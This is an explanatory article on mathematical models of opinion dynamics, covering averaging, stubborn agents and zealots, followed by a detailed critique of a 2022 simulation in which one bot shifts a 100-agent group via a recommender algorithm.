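# How a single bot or recommendation algorithm can shift a group's opinions indirectly

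## How opinions spread in a group, with and without a recommender

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change as its members see and react to one another's views. Physicists, sociologists, economists and computer scientists study it mostly by writing down a rule for how one person responds to others, then calculating whether a group that follows the rule ends in agreement, splits into camps or keeps drifting. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and lists the ways its models represent an opinion. It can be a yes or no, a point on a survey scale such as the European Social Survey's 0 to 10, or any number between 0 and 1. In the worked examples below, 0 and 1 are the two extremes on a question and 0.5 is undecided.

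Much of this theory is older than social media and assumes that people hear one another directly. On a large platform, they hear one another through a recommender, an algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees. It usually does this by predicting engagement, meaning observable reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. A recommender has no access to what people privately think, so it uses the behaviour of many users to predict what each one will do.

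Some of those users may be bots, which are accounts run by software. In most models, a bot never changes its opinion. Theorists call any group member whose opinion never changes a stubborn agent, or a zealot, and the mathematics is the same whether the account belongs to a program, a paid troll or a sincere partisan.

### Three routes from one account to a group

Suppose a town is debating a plan to close its main street to cars, and many residents follow the debate on a local social app. An automated account posts every day that the closure will put shops out of business. Ana reads one of these posts and turns against the plan. This is direct influence, in which a person changes opinion after seeing the bot's own content. Over dinner, Ana repeats the argument to her brother Ben, who does not use the app, and he turns against the plan too. Ben's change is peer-relayed influence, because someone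 the bot had already influenced persuaded him.

The account also likes and answers every angry post about the street that it can find. The app's recommender counts those reactions along with everyone else's, so it raises its estimate of how readily people in the town engage with such posts and puts more of them into residents' feeds. Carla has never seen the account and does not know Ana. She now reads several complaints a day, all written by real neighbours, and concludes that the plan is probably bad. This is model-mediated influence, in which the bot's behaviour changes what the recommender has learned and therefore what it shows to everyone.

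In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated a single bot in a network of 100 agents. They draw the same distinctions and call the route to Carla "machine-mediated indirect influence". They single it out because a change in a shared recommender can affect all of its users at once, whereas word of mouth travels from one person to the next.

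The other residents' reactions dilute the bot's, though. If 99 residents each react to 10 of every 100 angry posts and the bot reacts to all 100, the pooled reaction rate rises from 10% to 10.9%. Whether that increase changes anyone's feed depends on how the recommender turns its estimates into rankings.

### The averaging model

The psychologist John French proposed the simplest rule in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear now, their own included:

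$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to person $j$. Weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody moves beyond the most extreme opinions already in the group.

Groups that follow this rule usually end in agreement. If everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion, the group reaches consensus exactly when at least one member's opinion can reach all the others through a chain of listeners (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*).

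The consensus is a weighted average of the opinions people started with, and each member's weight measures their power over the group. In one of their examples, three people stand in a row. The middle one listens to both neighbours, and the outer two listen only to the middle one. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and to that of each neighbour they listen to. Because of this arrangement, the middle person's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the consensus, while each of the others' counts for 2/7.

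A stubborn agent is a member with all of its weight on itself, $w_{ii} = 1$. One such agent changes the outcome completely.

### One bot among 99 people

Suppose 99 people start with an opinion of 0.5 and one more account starts at 0.8. At each step, everyone adopts the average of all 100 opinions. If the extra account belongs to an ordinary person who follows the same rule, all 100 move to 0.503 in the first step and stay there.

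Now let the account be a bot that remains at 0.8. The first step is the same and takes the people to 0.503. But the bot has not moved, so the next average comes out a little higher, and the one after that higher again. Each step closes 1% of the remaining gap:

$$x(t) = 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.99^t$$

After 100 steps the group stands near 0.69, and in the end it arrives at 0.8. There is no recommender anywhere in this model.

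The bot's 1% share of the voices affects only how fast opinions move. One bot among 10,000 accounts also brings everybody to 0.8, but takes about a hundred times as many steps. The model does not specify what a step is (a post, a day, an election cycle), so people may well stop arguing about the question before their opinions get there.

A bot can shift the opinions of people who never hear from it directly. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) studied the DeGroot model with one stubborn agent and a set of ordinary agents who can all reach one another through chains of trust. Earlier work had assumed that every ordinary agent trusts the stubborn one. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that all the ordinary agents end at the stubborn agent's opinion even if only one of them trusts it directly.

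Suppose that, in the example, only Ana averages all 100 accounts, while the other 98 people average the 99 humans. Ana moves slightly towards the bot at each step, the others move towards Ana, and the gap now closes by 1/9,900 per step. The bot influences those 98 people only through other people. They still end up at 0.8, but after 100 steps they have barely moved from 0.5.

### A pull towards where one started

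The ease with which averaging models produce total agreement bothered their users early on. Robert Abelson, who built a continuous-time version, asked what a modeller would have to assume in order to get the lasting divisions that studies of real communities kept finding. Stubborn agents who disagree with one another are one answer. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen offered another, in which everybody is a little stubborn:

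$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how open the person is to influence. A person with $\lambda_i = 1$ follows the DeGroot rule, while a person with $\lambda_i = 0$ never changes their opinion and is therefore a bot in the sense used here. For values in between, the person's starting opinion still affects their opinion at every step.

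Give each of the 99 people a 10% pull of this kind, so that $\lambda = 0.9$, and leave everything else as it was. The group stops moving when

$$x = 0.9\,(0.99x + 0.01 \times 0.8) + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

which gives $x \approx 0.525$. At each step the bot pulls with a weight of 0.9% and the starting opinion with a weight of 10%, and the group comes to rest where the two pulls balance, about 8% of the way from 0.5 to 0.8. Most of that movement is over within 20 steps.

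| Steps | Everyone hears the bot | Only Ana hears the bot (group average) | Everyone hears the bot, with a 10% pull to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| 100 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.525 |
| 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.525 |

The first and last columns have the same bot, audience and starting opinions, but the final shift is 0.3 in one and 0.025 in the other, a factor of twelve. The size of the pull also matters a great deal. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the group settles near 0.65. The bot's share of the voices now affects where the group settles as well as how quickly. With the 10% pull, one bot among 10,000 accounts moves the group by less than 0.0003.

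A lone agent's influence in a model depends heavily on the update rule, which is the assumption about how people revise their opinions. When one bot moves a crowd in a simulation, much of the effect may come from that rule. To attribute the effect to a recommender, researchers also need to check what the same bot does without one.

Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the Friedkin-Johnsen model, unlike many of its rivals, has experimental support in small and medium-sized groups. This is some reason to think it describes real people better, and so to take the smaller figure more seriously. But a laboratory discussion group differs greatly from a platform with millions of users, and the strength of the pull presumably varies by topic.

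Bounded confidence models instead change the rule so that people take in only opinions within a set distance of their own, and groups tend to break up into clusters. Krause and, separately, Deffuant and Weisbuch developed these models for opinions on a continuous scale. If the set distance were 0.2 in the example above, the bot would have no effect, because its opinion is 0.3 away from everyone else's.

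### What theory says about stubborn agents

The best-known results on single stubborn agents come from the voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions and, at random moments, copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, placed one zealot on an infinite grid of people and solved the model exactly. His zealot is less stubborn than the bot above because it copies its neighbours like everyone else, though it also switches on its own to the opinion it favours.

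The zealot's influence depends on the shape of the grid. When people stand in a line or on a flat grid, everyone's average opinion eventually approaches the zealot's. On the line, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. On the flat grid, it shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so squaring the elapsed time only halves the gap. How strongly the zealot favours its opinion hardly matters in either case.

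In three dimensions, the zealot cannot win over the whole group. Its effect fades in inverse proportion to distance, and faster in higher dimensions. In one of Mobilia's numerical cases, a person four steps from the zealot ends with a 51.7% chance of holding the favoured opinion, compared with 50% without the zealot.

Tracing an opinion backwards shows why. Ana holds her view because she copied someone, who had earlier copied someone else, and so on. This trail is a random walk through the network. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) uses this method for the voter model with fully stubborn agents, or zealots. A trail stops when it reaches a zealot, since a zealot has copied nobody. A random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to reach any given point eventually. In three dimensions it may never reach that point, and a zealot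 has no influence on people whose trails never reach it.

Real groups are finite, which favours the zealot. If a lone stubborn agent's influence can reach everyone in a finite group, every trail eventually ends at that agent, though this can take a long time. On a large, finite grid of three or more dimensions, the time the zealot needs to affect a sizeable part of the group is proportional to the number of people in it, according to Mobilia's formulas. The time in the averaging example scales the same way.

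To take over a group, the agent must also have no stubborn opponent. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people meet in pairs at random, and each ordinary person moves part or all of the way towards the opinion of whomever they meet. If all the stubborn agents whose influence reaches a person agree, that person converges to their opinion, but if any two disagree, the person's opinion never settles. In the smallest case, one ordinary person hears two stubborn agents, with opinions 0 and 1, equally often and moves halfway towards whichever one they have just heard. That person's opinion wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1 forever and averages 0.5.

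When two ordinary people stand in a line between those same two stubborn agents, their average opinions depend on their positions. The one next to the agent at 0 averages 1/3, and the other averages 2/3. This effect mostly disappears in large networks that mix quickly relative to the share of links leading to stubborn agents, where the long-run average is nearly the same for most people.

A few committed opponents can stop a bot from converting everyone. Mobilia and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found that a small number of zealots on each side is enough to keep a population of voters from ever reaching consensus. A few stubborn people also limit the bot's effect in the averaging example. If 9 of the 99 people never move from 0.5, the other 90 settle at 0.53, the average of the ten fixed accounts, and the bot shifts them only a tenth as far as it did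 before. Since almost any real dispute has committed people on more than one side, the lone bot that converts everybody is best treated as a limiting case.

In a finite group, an unopposed stubborn agent wins from any position that can reach everyone, but when it faces opposition, its influence also depends on where it is placed. Yildiz and colleagues studied where to place stubborn agents in the voter model in 2013. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, extended the problem to a model in which ordinary people also grow more stubborn over time.

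### Where a recommender enters

All of these models fix in advance who listens to whom, but a recommender changes this over time. In the DeGroot formula, the weight $w_{ij}$ then depends partly on how often the feed shows $j$'s posts to $i$, and the feed depends on what everyone has engaged with so far.

The three routes of influence require different weights. Direct influence requires a person to give the bot a positive weight. Peer-relayed influence requires a chain of positive weights that leads to the bot through other people. Model-mediated influence requires neither, because the bot's behaviour changes the weights that people give one another. People's reactions change along with their opinions, so the weights and opinions can keep changing each other.

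A bot can shift a town's opinions through the recommender alone. Suppose 49 residents hold an opinion of 0.4, 49 hold 0.6, and none of them ever sees the bot. If the feed shows everyone equally, averaging brings the town to 0.5. If the bot's reactions lead the recommender to give the residents at 0.6 55% of everybody's attention, the town settles at 0.51.

Under averaging, however, reweighting human opinions can never move the group beyond the most extreme opinion that some human already holds. When all 99 people start at 0.5, as in the main example, reweighting has no effect.

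That ceiling comes from the averaging rule. If agreement makes people more confident, two people who both lean slightly one way can push each other further in that direction. A feed that keeps bringing such people together can then move a group to opinions more extreme than any its members started with. The 2022 simulation by Pescetelli and colleagues uses a rule of this kind.

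## The simulation in which one bot moved 100 agents

Pescetelli and colleagues built their simulation because they doubted the conclusion that political bots change few minds. Researchers who studied Russian accounts on Twitter had drawn this conclusion after finding that most users who interacted with the accounts already held strong views on the same side. This reasoning covers only direct influence. If a bot also changes what a shared recommender shows to everybody, a study of the people who interacted with the bot can miss most of its effect. Comparing them with people who never interacted with it might not help, since the bot could have shifted both groups.

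A simulation avoids this difficulty because researchers can run it twice, once with the bot and once without. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian published two versions. *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics* (2022) describes the earlier one, from the 2021 Complex Networks conference. The later one, published in *Applied Network Science* in July 2022, makes different assumptions about which posts people engage with and how much they trust them, and its bot shifts the group's average opinion more.

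### One time step in the journal version

The network has 100 agents, and any agent's posts can appear in any other agent's feed. Each agent holds a private opinion between 0.01 and 0.99 on a yes-or-no question. Opinions above 0.5 favour yes, those below favour no, and the distance from 0.5 is the agent's confidence. An agent at 0.9 is fairly sure of yes, while one at 0.45 leans slightly towards no. Starting opinions come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at the ends of the scale.

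Every agent also has an expressed opinion, which is its private opinion plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent with a private opinion of 0.50 may express 0.58 in one step and 0.43 in the next. The recommender uses only expressed opinions and engagement.

At each step the recommender shows every agent the expressed opinion of one other account. It picks the account with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. Here the event is engagement, and the only predictor is the distance $D$ between the agent's own last expressed opinion and the opinion in its feed:

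$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bD$$

The program fits $a$ and $b$ to the engagement records of all the agents together. If agents have engaged more often with opinions close to their own, $b$ is negative and the feed favours accounts with opinions close to the reader's. There are no records at the start, so for the first ten steps the program fills the feeds at random and leaves everyone's opinion unchanged.

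The agent then either engages with the post or ignores it. Chance decides, with a probability that combines two tendencies, one to engage with opinions like one's own and the other to engage with confident opinions:

$$P(\text{engage}) = 0.2 \times \text{similarity} + 0.8 \times \text{extremity}$$

Pescetelli and colleagues set the weighting parameter, alpha, to 0.2, which gives extremity four times the weight of similarity. Extremity is twice the post's distance from 0.5, so a post at 0.5 scores 0 and a post at either end of the scale scores 1. The team describes similarity as the absolute distance between the post and the agent's private opinion, but that distance grows as opinions become less alike. Taking similarity as 1 minus the distance gives the behaviour they describe.

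An agent that ignores the post keeps its opinion. An agent that engages revises its opinion by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence:

$$x' = \frac{xO}{xO + (1-x)(1-O)}, \qquad O = 0.5 + 0.2\,(E - 0.5)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's private opinion, $E$ is the opinion in the post, and $O$ is that opinion adjusted for the agent's limited trust. The trust factor is 0.2, on a scale from 0, where the agent would learn nothing from any post, to 1, where it would trust every post fully. The team added this adjustment because, without it, agents who engaged with distant opinions changed their own by unrealistically large amounts.

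The bot stays at 0.8 throughout, which makes it fairly confident but not unusual. With the starting distribution above, about 12 of the 100 agents begin at least as far from 0.5, roughly half of them on the bot's side.

### One meeting with the bot

Suppose Ana is undecided, at 0.50, and her feed shows her the bot's post at 0.80. The similarity score is 0.7 and the extremity score is 0.6, so she engages with probability

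$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.62$$

(Using distance instead of similarity in the formula would give 0.54.) A post at 0.50 from another undecided person would have had only a 20% chance of getting a reaction from her.

If she engages, the trust discount first brings the bot's 0.80 down to 0.56. Bayes' rule then gives

$$x' = \frac{0.50 \times 0.56}{0.50 \times 0.56 + 0.50 \times 0.44} = 0.56$$

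Ana moves from 0.50 to 0.56. She had no view of her own to weigh against the post, so she adopts its discounted opinion.

The rule differs from averaging when the agent and the bot already agree. An agent at 0.80 who engages with the bot, also at 0.80, moves to about 0.84, whereas averaging would leave the agent at 0.80. Under Bayes' rule, the post counts as new evidence from a separate source, and two separate sources that agree justify more confidence than either one alone. If Ana engages only with the bot, she reaches 0.81 after six engagements, passing the bot's 0.80, and 0.92 after ten.

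This rule lets opinions become more extreme than averaging would allow. Pescetelli and colleagues prefer it because it matches laboratory experiments in which people became more confident when they agreed and less confident when they disagreed. They also call it a best case, used to measure what bots could do if people were rational.

The second argument seems weaker. If one account repeats the same opinion six times, the agents count it as six separate pieces of evidence, which a rational person would not do. They also count posts from neighbours who have already influenced one another as separate evidence. Much of the escalation in the model probably comes from this double counting. Real people may well double count too, which would make the rule realistic, but then it would no longer describe a best case.

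### With and without the bot

Pescetelli and colleagues ran the model for 100 steps, 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it. They paired each run with the bot with a run without it that had the same settings, starting opinions and random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. The team acknowledges that paired runs do not match in every later event. Once the bot has changed one agent's opinion, other agents see different posts and react differently, and some of those differences have nothing to do with a pull towards 0.8.

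On average, the bot shifted the group's mean opinion by more than 10 percentage points. This is between the shifts after 100 steps of averaging, which were 2.5 points with the 10% pull and 19 points without it. The steps are not really comparable, because an averaging agent hears all 100 accounts at every step, while an agent in the simulation sees one post and may ignore it.

The 10-point figure is an average over runs in which the group's mean opinion sometimes converged to 0 and sometimes to 1. Agents who agree reinforce each other, so a group that drifts a little to one side tends to keep going. Without the bot, neither end has an advantage, so the average over many runs should stay near 0.5. A 10-point rise in that average could come from ten runs in a hundred ending at 1 instead of 0, with no lasting change in the other ninety.

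The same caution applies to the paper's most striking result, that virtually every agent shifted by between 11 and 15 points. Pescetelli and colleagues compared each agent's opinion in the run with the bot to the same agent's opinion in the run without it. Every agent's difference is close to 0 points when both runs of a pair end near 1, and close to 100 when they end at opposite extremes. One would expect a range as narrow as 11 to 15 points if the figures are averages over all the pairs and the bot changed the ending in roughly one pair in eight.

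Every replication also draws new starting opinions, so the 17th agent in one replication is unrelated to the 17th agent in the next. Averaged over 100 replications, all the agents would show much the same shift. If the figures are such averages, learning that every agent shifted adds little to learning that the mean did. This interpretation is uncertain because some runs had not settled at either end. The bot's pull sometimes kept agents near 0.5 for a long time when they were heading towards 0.

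The direction of the shift is better evidence that the bot was responsible. If the paired runs had drifted apart by chance, about as many agents would have moved away from 0.8 as towards it. When the team kept the signs of the differences, they found that most agents had moved towards the bot.

About two of the 100 agents engaged with the bot's posts at each step. Over the 90 steps after the random start, that adds up to about 180 engagements, an average of nearly two per agent. In their discussion, Pescetelli and colleagues describe the agents who engaged directly as a minority of 2% and contrast this with the shift in the whole population, but 2% is the rate per step. The journal paper's title refers to influence "without direct human-bot interaction", yet each of these engagements is a case of direct influence.

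The team reports that agents who engaged with the bot changed their opinions by 26% on average, measured as the absolute difference between the opinion before and after, but this figure does not fit the published equations. Under the update rule, a single engagement can move an agent by at most about 6 points if the post is at 0.8, and about 10 if it is at 1. Without the trust discount, a post at 0.8 would move an undecided agent by 30 points, so a change of 26 would be plausible. Perhaps the figure comes from an earlier version of the code or measures something other than a single engagement. The mean shift may rest on the same code, so the discrepancy may affect that result too.

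### What the recommender learned

Pescetelli and colleagues tested whether the bot had affected the recommender by comparing the slope $b$ at the last step of each run. It averaged -4.86 without the bot and -4.08 with it, a statistically significant difference (Welch's t-test, p < 0.001).

A negative slope means that the recommender predicts less engagement as the distance between two opinions grows. Without the bot, each additional 0.1 of distance lowers the predicted odds of engagement by about 38%. With the bot, it lowers them by about 34%. Adding one account therefore slightly weakened the predicted effect of distance for all agents. Model-mediated influence requires a change like this in the shared model, but the measurement does not show that the change altered any agent's feed.

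The team attributes the negative sign to the agents' preference for similar opinions, but their preference for extreme opinions may also contribute. Once a group has gathered near one end of the scale, most posts are both extreme and close to the reader's own opinion, and they get many reactions. The random posts from the first steps were more moderate and further from the reader's opinion, and they got fewer reactions. In a regression with distance as the only predictor, the whole difference would appear as an effect of distance.

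In runs of 300 steps, agents engaged less when the bot was present, because in some of these runs it kept the group near the undecided middle, where posts attract few reactions. But when the agents started with an average opinion of 0.4, the bot temporarily raised engagement, because its opinion was at first the most confident.

Pescetelli and colleagues also varied the bot's opinion and the group's starting average, and found that the bot shifted the group more when the two were further apart. This follows from their rules, under which an extreme post attracts more engagement and counts as stronger evidence when somebody does engage.

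In another test, the researchers removed the bot after 40 steps. Its direct influence stopped at once, but at step 100 all the agents still showed some shift, though much less than in the main results. Some of the bot's effect therefore lasted at least 60 steps after its removal, but most of it seems to have required the bot's continued presence. The size of the difference is hard to judge because, according to the figure captions, the individual shifts of 11 to 15 points in the main results come from step 300, when the agents had had three times as long to diverge.

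### The conference version

The earlier model also has 100 agents, ten random steps and the same kind of recommender, but nearly all its other assumptions differ. Starting opinions come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, cut off at the ends of the scale. Because that standard deviation is as wide as the whole scale, the opinions are scattered almost evenly across it, with an average close to 0.5. The noise in expressed opinions also has a standard deviation of 1, so a post reveals very little about its author's private opinion.

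The engagement rule is the most important difference. In the conference version, the probability that an agent engages equals the distance between its opinion and the post:

$$P(\text{engage}) = |T_i - O_j|$$

$T_i$ is the agent's private opinion and $O_j$ is the opinion in the post it sees. Agents engage most with posts furthest from their own view and never with posts that match it exactly. Pescetelli and colleagues justify this on the grounds that sensational and surprising content gets attention online. There is also no trust discount, so a single engagement has a far larger effect. The table below shows what happens under each version's rules when an agent's feed contains a bot post with an opinion of 0.8.

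| Agent's opinion before | Journal version: chance of engaging | Journal version: opinion after engaging | Conference version: chance of engaging | Conference version: opinion after engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.24 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.56 | 30% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.84 | 0% | – |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.92 | 10% | 0.97 |

In the conference version, the bot attracts its opponents and changes their minds in one go. In the journal version, it gets reactions from almost anybody and shifts their opinions a little at a time, though those who already agree with it react most readily.

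In the conference version, the bot shifted the mean opinion by 5%, about half as much as in the later version. Around 2.5 agents engaged with the bot per step, and these agents changed their opinions by 30% on average. The bot's direct influence was strongest early on. As the group's opinions moved towards the bot's, its posts became less distant and therefore, under this rule, less engaging. The bot also raised engagement considerably across the group.

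The abstract describes an experiment with no direct connections between the bot and the human agents. Pescetelli and colleagues removed the bot's network links, but the recommender could still put the bot's posts in agents' feeds, where 2.5 agents per step engaged with them.

Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Individual agents' shifts between paired runs range from 33 to 48 points in the results section, but from 2 to 48 in the discussion. The bot's opinion is 0.8 in the methods and 0.7 in a later passage. The discussion also gives 30% as the average shift across the population, but in the results that is the average change among agents who engaged with the bot, and the population's shift is 5%.

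A mean shift of 5 points is compatible with individual shifts of 33 to 48 if the individual figures ignore direction, because moves towards and away from the bot would then cancel only in the mean. In that case, the individual figures are weak evidence of influence. Two opinions picked at random from the scale differ by 33 points on average, so two runs that diverged by chance could differ this much. The signed comparison in the journal version avoids this problem, so its smaller range of 11 to 15 points is the better estimate.

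The supplement to the conference paper tests two more engagement rules. In one, agents prefer posts close to their own opinion, and Pescetelli and colleagues conclude that their main results "might be sensitive" to the choice of rule. In the other, agents engage with posts that are either very similar to their own opinion or very different from it, and tend to ignore those in between. Under that rule, the runs with and without the bot did not differ. The researchers attribute this to like-minded agents reinforcing one another until the bot no longer influenced them.

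This null result appears only in a supplement, but it deserves more attention. It comes from the same network, recommender and bot, and its rule is plausible because people do react both to posts they agree with and to posts that outrage them. The bot shifts the group in both the main conference model and the journal model, which supports the effect because the two models make nearly opposite assumptions about distance. However, the effect disappears under this third assumption, which is also reasonable.

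### Limits the authors acknowledge

Pescetelli and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that its findings are specific to their choice of parameters. They did not vary the network's size or structure. Their agents hold a single opinion on a single scale, whereas real beliefs have many parts, and their recommender is much simpler than the ones on real platforms. They speculate that more complex recommenders would share the weakness to some degree if they use some people's behaviour to predict what others will do. They think this would be difficult to test on a real platform, because researchers can rarely run randomised trials there and companies keep their recommenders secret.

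Network size may be the most serious of these gaps. The team describes its result as a lower bound on algorithmic influence because it used only one bot, but one account in 100 is a large share. The same share of a platform with 10 million users would be 100,000 accounts. Neither version shows how the effect changes when one bot is in a network of a thousand or a million people.

The journal paper is less consistent about the update rule. Its discussion describes the results as robust to different opinion update functions, but two pages later it warns that some findings may depend on the one used. The supplementary tests it describes vary the weight on similarity, the starting opinions, the length of the run and the removal of the bot, but not the update rule. Escalation between agents who agree depends on that rule, so a run with plain averaging instead would have been informative.

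The accepted manuscript of the conference paper ends with a short list headed "new analysis", apparently the authors' note to themselves. Two of the items, signed differences between paired runs and a comparison of the recommender's coefficients, appear in the journal version. The last item is "isolate the bot", but the journal paper contains no run in which the bot can affect the recommender while its own posts stay out of everyone's feed.

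## Whether the recommender carried the bot's influence

Pescetelli and colleagues ran their simulation with and without the bot. The difference between those conditions measures the bot's total effect, but not how much of it came through the recommender. The published equations help because they specify what each part of the model should do, and we can derive some of the consequences with a little arithmetic. The team does not report most of these consequences, and they hold only if the program matches the description.

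Part of that total is direct influence, since Pescetelli and colleagues let the feed deliver the bot's posts even in the version without network links. Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, count retweeting, mentioning or replying to a bot on Twitter as direct interaction, and following a bot and seeing its posts as indirect exposure. By that standard, simulated agents who react to the bot's posts interact with it directly, and those who ignore the posts are still exposed to it.

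### How a group tips to one side

The Bayesian update looks simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's confidence in yes and its confidence in no:

$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + \ln\frac{O}{1-O}$$

An undecided agent, at 0.50, has log-odds of 0. Each post an agent engages with shifts its log-odds by an amount that depends only on the post, and the shift does not fade. A bot post at 0.8 adds 0.24, and a post at 0.2 subtracts 0.24. An undecided agent that engages with five of the bot's posts and no others moves from 0.50 to 0.77. This is about the 26% change that the team reports for a single encounter, but one update cannot produce a change that large. An agent at 0.99 would need to engage with 19 posts at 0.2 to become undecided again.

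If the agents lean slightly towards yes, the posts they see add slightly more than they subtract, so the lean grows and the next posts add even more. If the feed picked posts at random, a small lean would grow by roughly 12% per step with the journal version's settings, doubling about every six steps. These figures are approximations from the equations, and the team doesn't give them. Averaging never amplifies a lean in this way, because a group that averages its own opinions stays where it is unless a stubborn agent pulls it.

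A group like this eventually moves away from the middle, and small chance differences in the starting opinions can determine the direction. The average of 100 starting opinions with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.02, which is enough to tip the group one way or the other.

The team's mean shift combines groups that went to 0 with groups that went to 1, so it probably mostly reflects how many groups ended on a different side because of the bot. The main paper doesn't report how many runs ended on each side, which would be more informative than the mean and would help readers judge how reliable the result is. If every run ends near 0 or 1, the share ending at 1 in a hundred runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent sets of a hundred has a standard error of about 7. Pairing the runs should reduce the error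 by an amount that depends on how often the two runs in a pair end on different sides. The team also found an effect at other settings, which makes a chance result less likely.

When the team removed the bot at step 40, little of the shift remained at step 100, which fits the tipping account poorly. A group that has already tipped should stay tipped, and Pescetelli and colleagues write that their pilot runs converged long before step 100. Perhaps many groups were still undecided at step 40, or the learned feed slows tipping.

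### What a change in the slope could do

The recommender scores a post at distance $D$ from the reader as $a + bD$. The bot's presence changed the average final slope $b$ from -4.86 to -4.08.

With a slope of either -4.86 or -4.08, a post at a distance of 0.1 from the reader scores higher than one at 0.5. Any negative slope ranks posts from nearest to furthest, and the intercept $a$ is the same for every post, so it cannot change the order. If the feed shows each agent the top-scoring post, both recommenders pick the same post for the same reader from the same set, so the difference between the slopes, though statistically significant, could not have changed any feed. The team does not discuss this, though it follows directly from their equation.

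The argument could fail in two ways. First, the feed might select posts partly by chance. If it drew posts at random in proportion to their predicted odds of engagement, the closer post would be 7.0 times as likely to appear as the further one without the bot, and 5.1 times as likely with it, so the bot would lead agents to see distant opinions somewhat more often. But the paper describes posts as "ranked" and the feed as offering what the agent is most likely to engage with. Neither its methods nor its descriptions of the supplementary figures mention a random draw after the first ten steps.

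The other is a change of sign. The reported slopes are negative, but they come from the last step only, and the slopes were probably positive at first. Agents in the journal version weight extremity four times as heavily as similarity, and most of them start near the middle, so extreme posts are also far from their own opinions. Averaged over random pairs from the starting population, the equations give an engagement rate of about 39% at a distance of 0, 43% at 0.3 and 58% at 0.6. A regression on the first ten steps should therefore produce a positive slope, and a feed that followed it would show each agent the opinion furthest from its own.

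The outcomes of the runs support the same conclusion. Pescetelli and colleagues report that the group's average opinion went to 0 or 1, so agents on each side must have kept seeing posts from the other side for some time. If the feed had shown the nearest opinion from step 11 onwards, agents at 0.6 would have mostly seen posts around 0.6 and grown more confident of yes, while agents at 0.4 would have grown more confident of no. The group would have split into two camps of about equal size, with its average staying close to 0.5, and the bot would have mostly reached agents who were already moving towards 1.

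A slope that starts positive and later turns negative would explain this. Showing people the furthest opinions pulls both sides towards the middle, and the group can then drift together to one end. Once there, its posts are extreme but close to every reader's own opinion, so they attract many reactions and the fitted slope falls below zero. This sequence is a conjecture. If it is right, the bot could have changed everybody's feed by making the slope change sign earlier or later, which would be a strong form of model-mediated influence. A plot of the slope at each step would settle the matter, but the paper does not include one.

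Even then, the cause of the change would be uncertain. If the bot reacts to posts as other agents do, it supplies only about 1% of the engagement records. The other 99% come from agents whose opinions had been diverging from those in the paired run for 90 steps. A group that stays near the middle produces different records from one that has moved to 1, so the recommender's slopes could differ because the bot had shifted opinions by the other two routes, without the recommender contributing to the shift.

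### The missing run with a random feed

Pescetelli and colleagues conclude that a simple recommender "dramatically increases the influence of a bot on the population". Supporting this requires comparing the bot's effect under the learned feed with its effect under a feed that learns nothing, but they report no run with the second kind of feed. The feed is random for the first ten steps, but no agent changes its opinion during those steps, so they can't serve as the comparison.

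| Run | Reported? | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feed, no bot | Yes | Baseline for the learned feed |
| Learned feed, bot present | Yes | The bot's total effect with a recommender |
| Random feed, no bot | No | Baseline for the random feed |
| Random feed, bot present | No | The bot's effect without a recommender |
| Learned feed, bot's reactions recorded but its posts hidden | No | Model-mediated influence alone |

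The recommender's contribution would be the bot's effect under the learned feed minus its effect under the random feed. The last run in the table would show whether any of that contribution came from what the recommender learned from the bot.

The equations allow a rough guess at how much the bot would shift opinions without a recommender. Under a random feed, the bot supplies one post in a hundred, which raises the average opinion that agents see from 0.500 to 0.503. The group's starting average already varies by about 0.02 in either direction by chance, so a nudge of 0.003 matters only in close cases. It would make the group tip towards 1 about 55% of the time instead of 50%. If every run ends near 0 or 1, the mean shifts by about 5 points, perhaps half of what the team found. The guess leaves out a good deal, and a simulation could easily show that it is off by a factor of two.

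Some evidence suggests that the recommender supplied part of the rest. A random feed would show the bot to one agent per step on average. Agents engage with a post at 0.8 no more than 68% of the time, so the bot would get at most 0.7 reactions per step. Pescetelli and colleagues report about two reactions per step, so the bot's posts must have appeared in about three feeds per step. The recommender seems to have roughly tripled the bot's audience.

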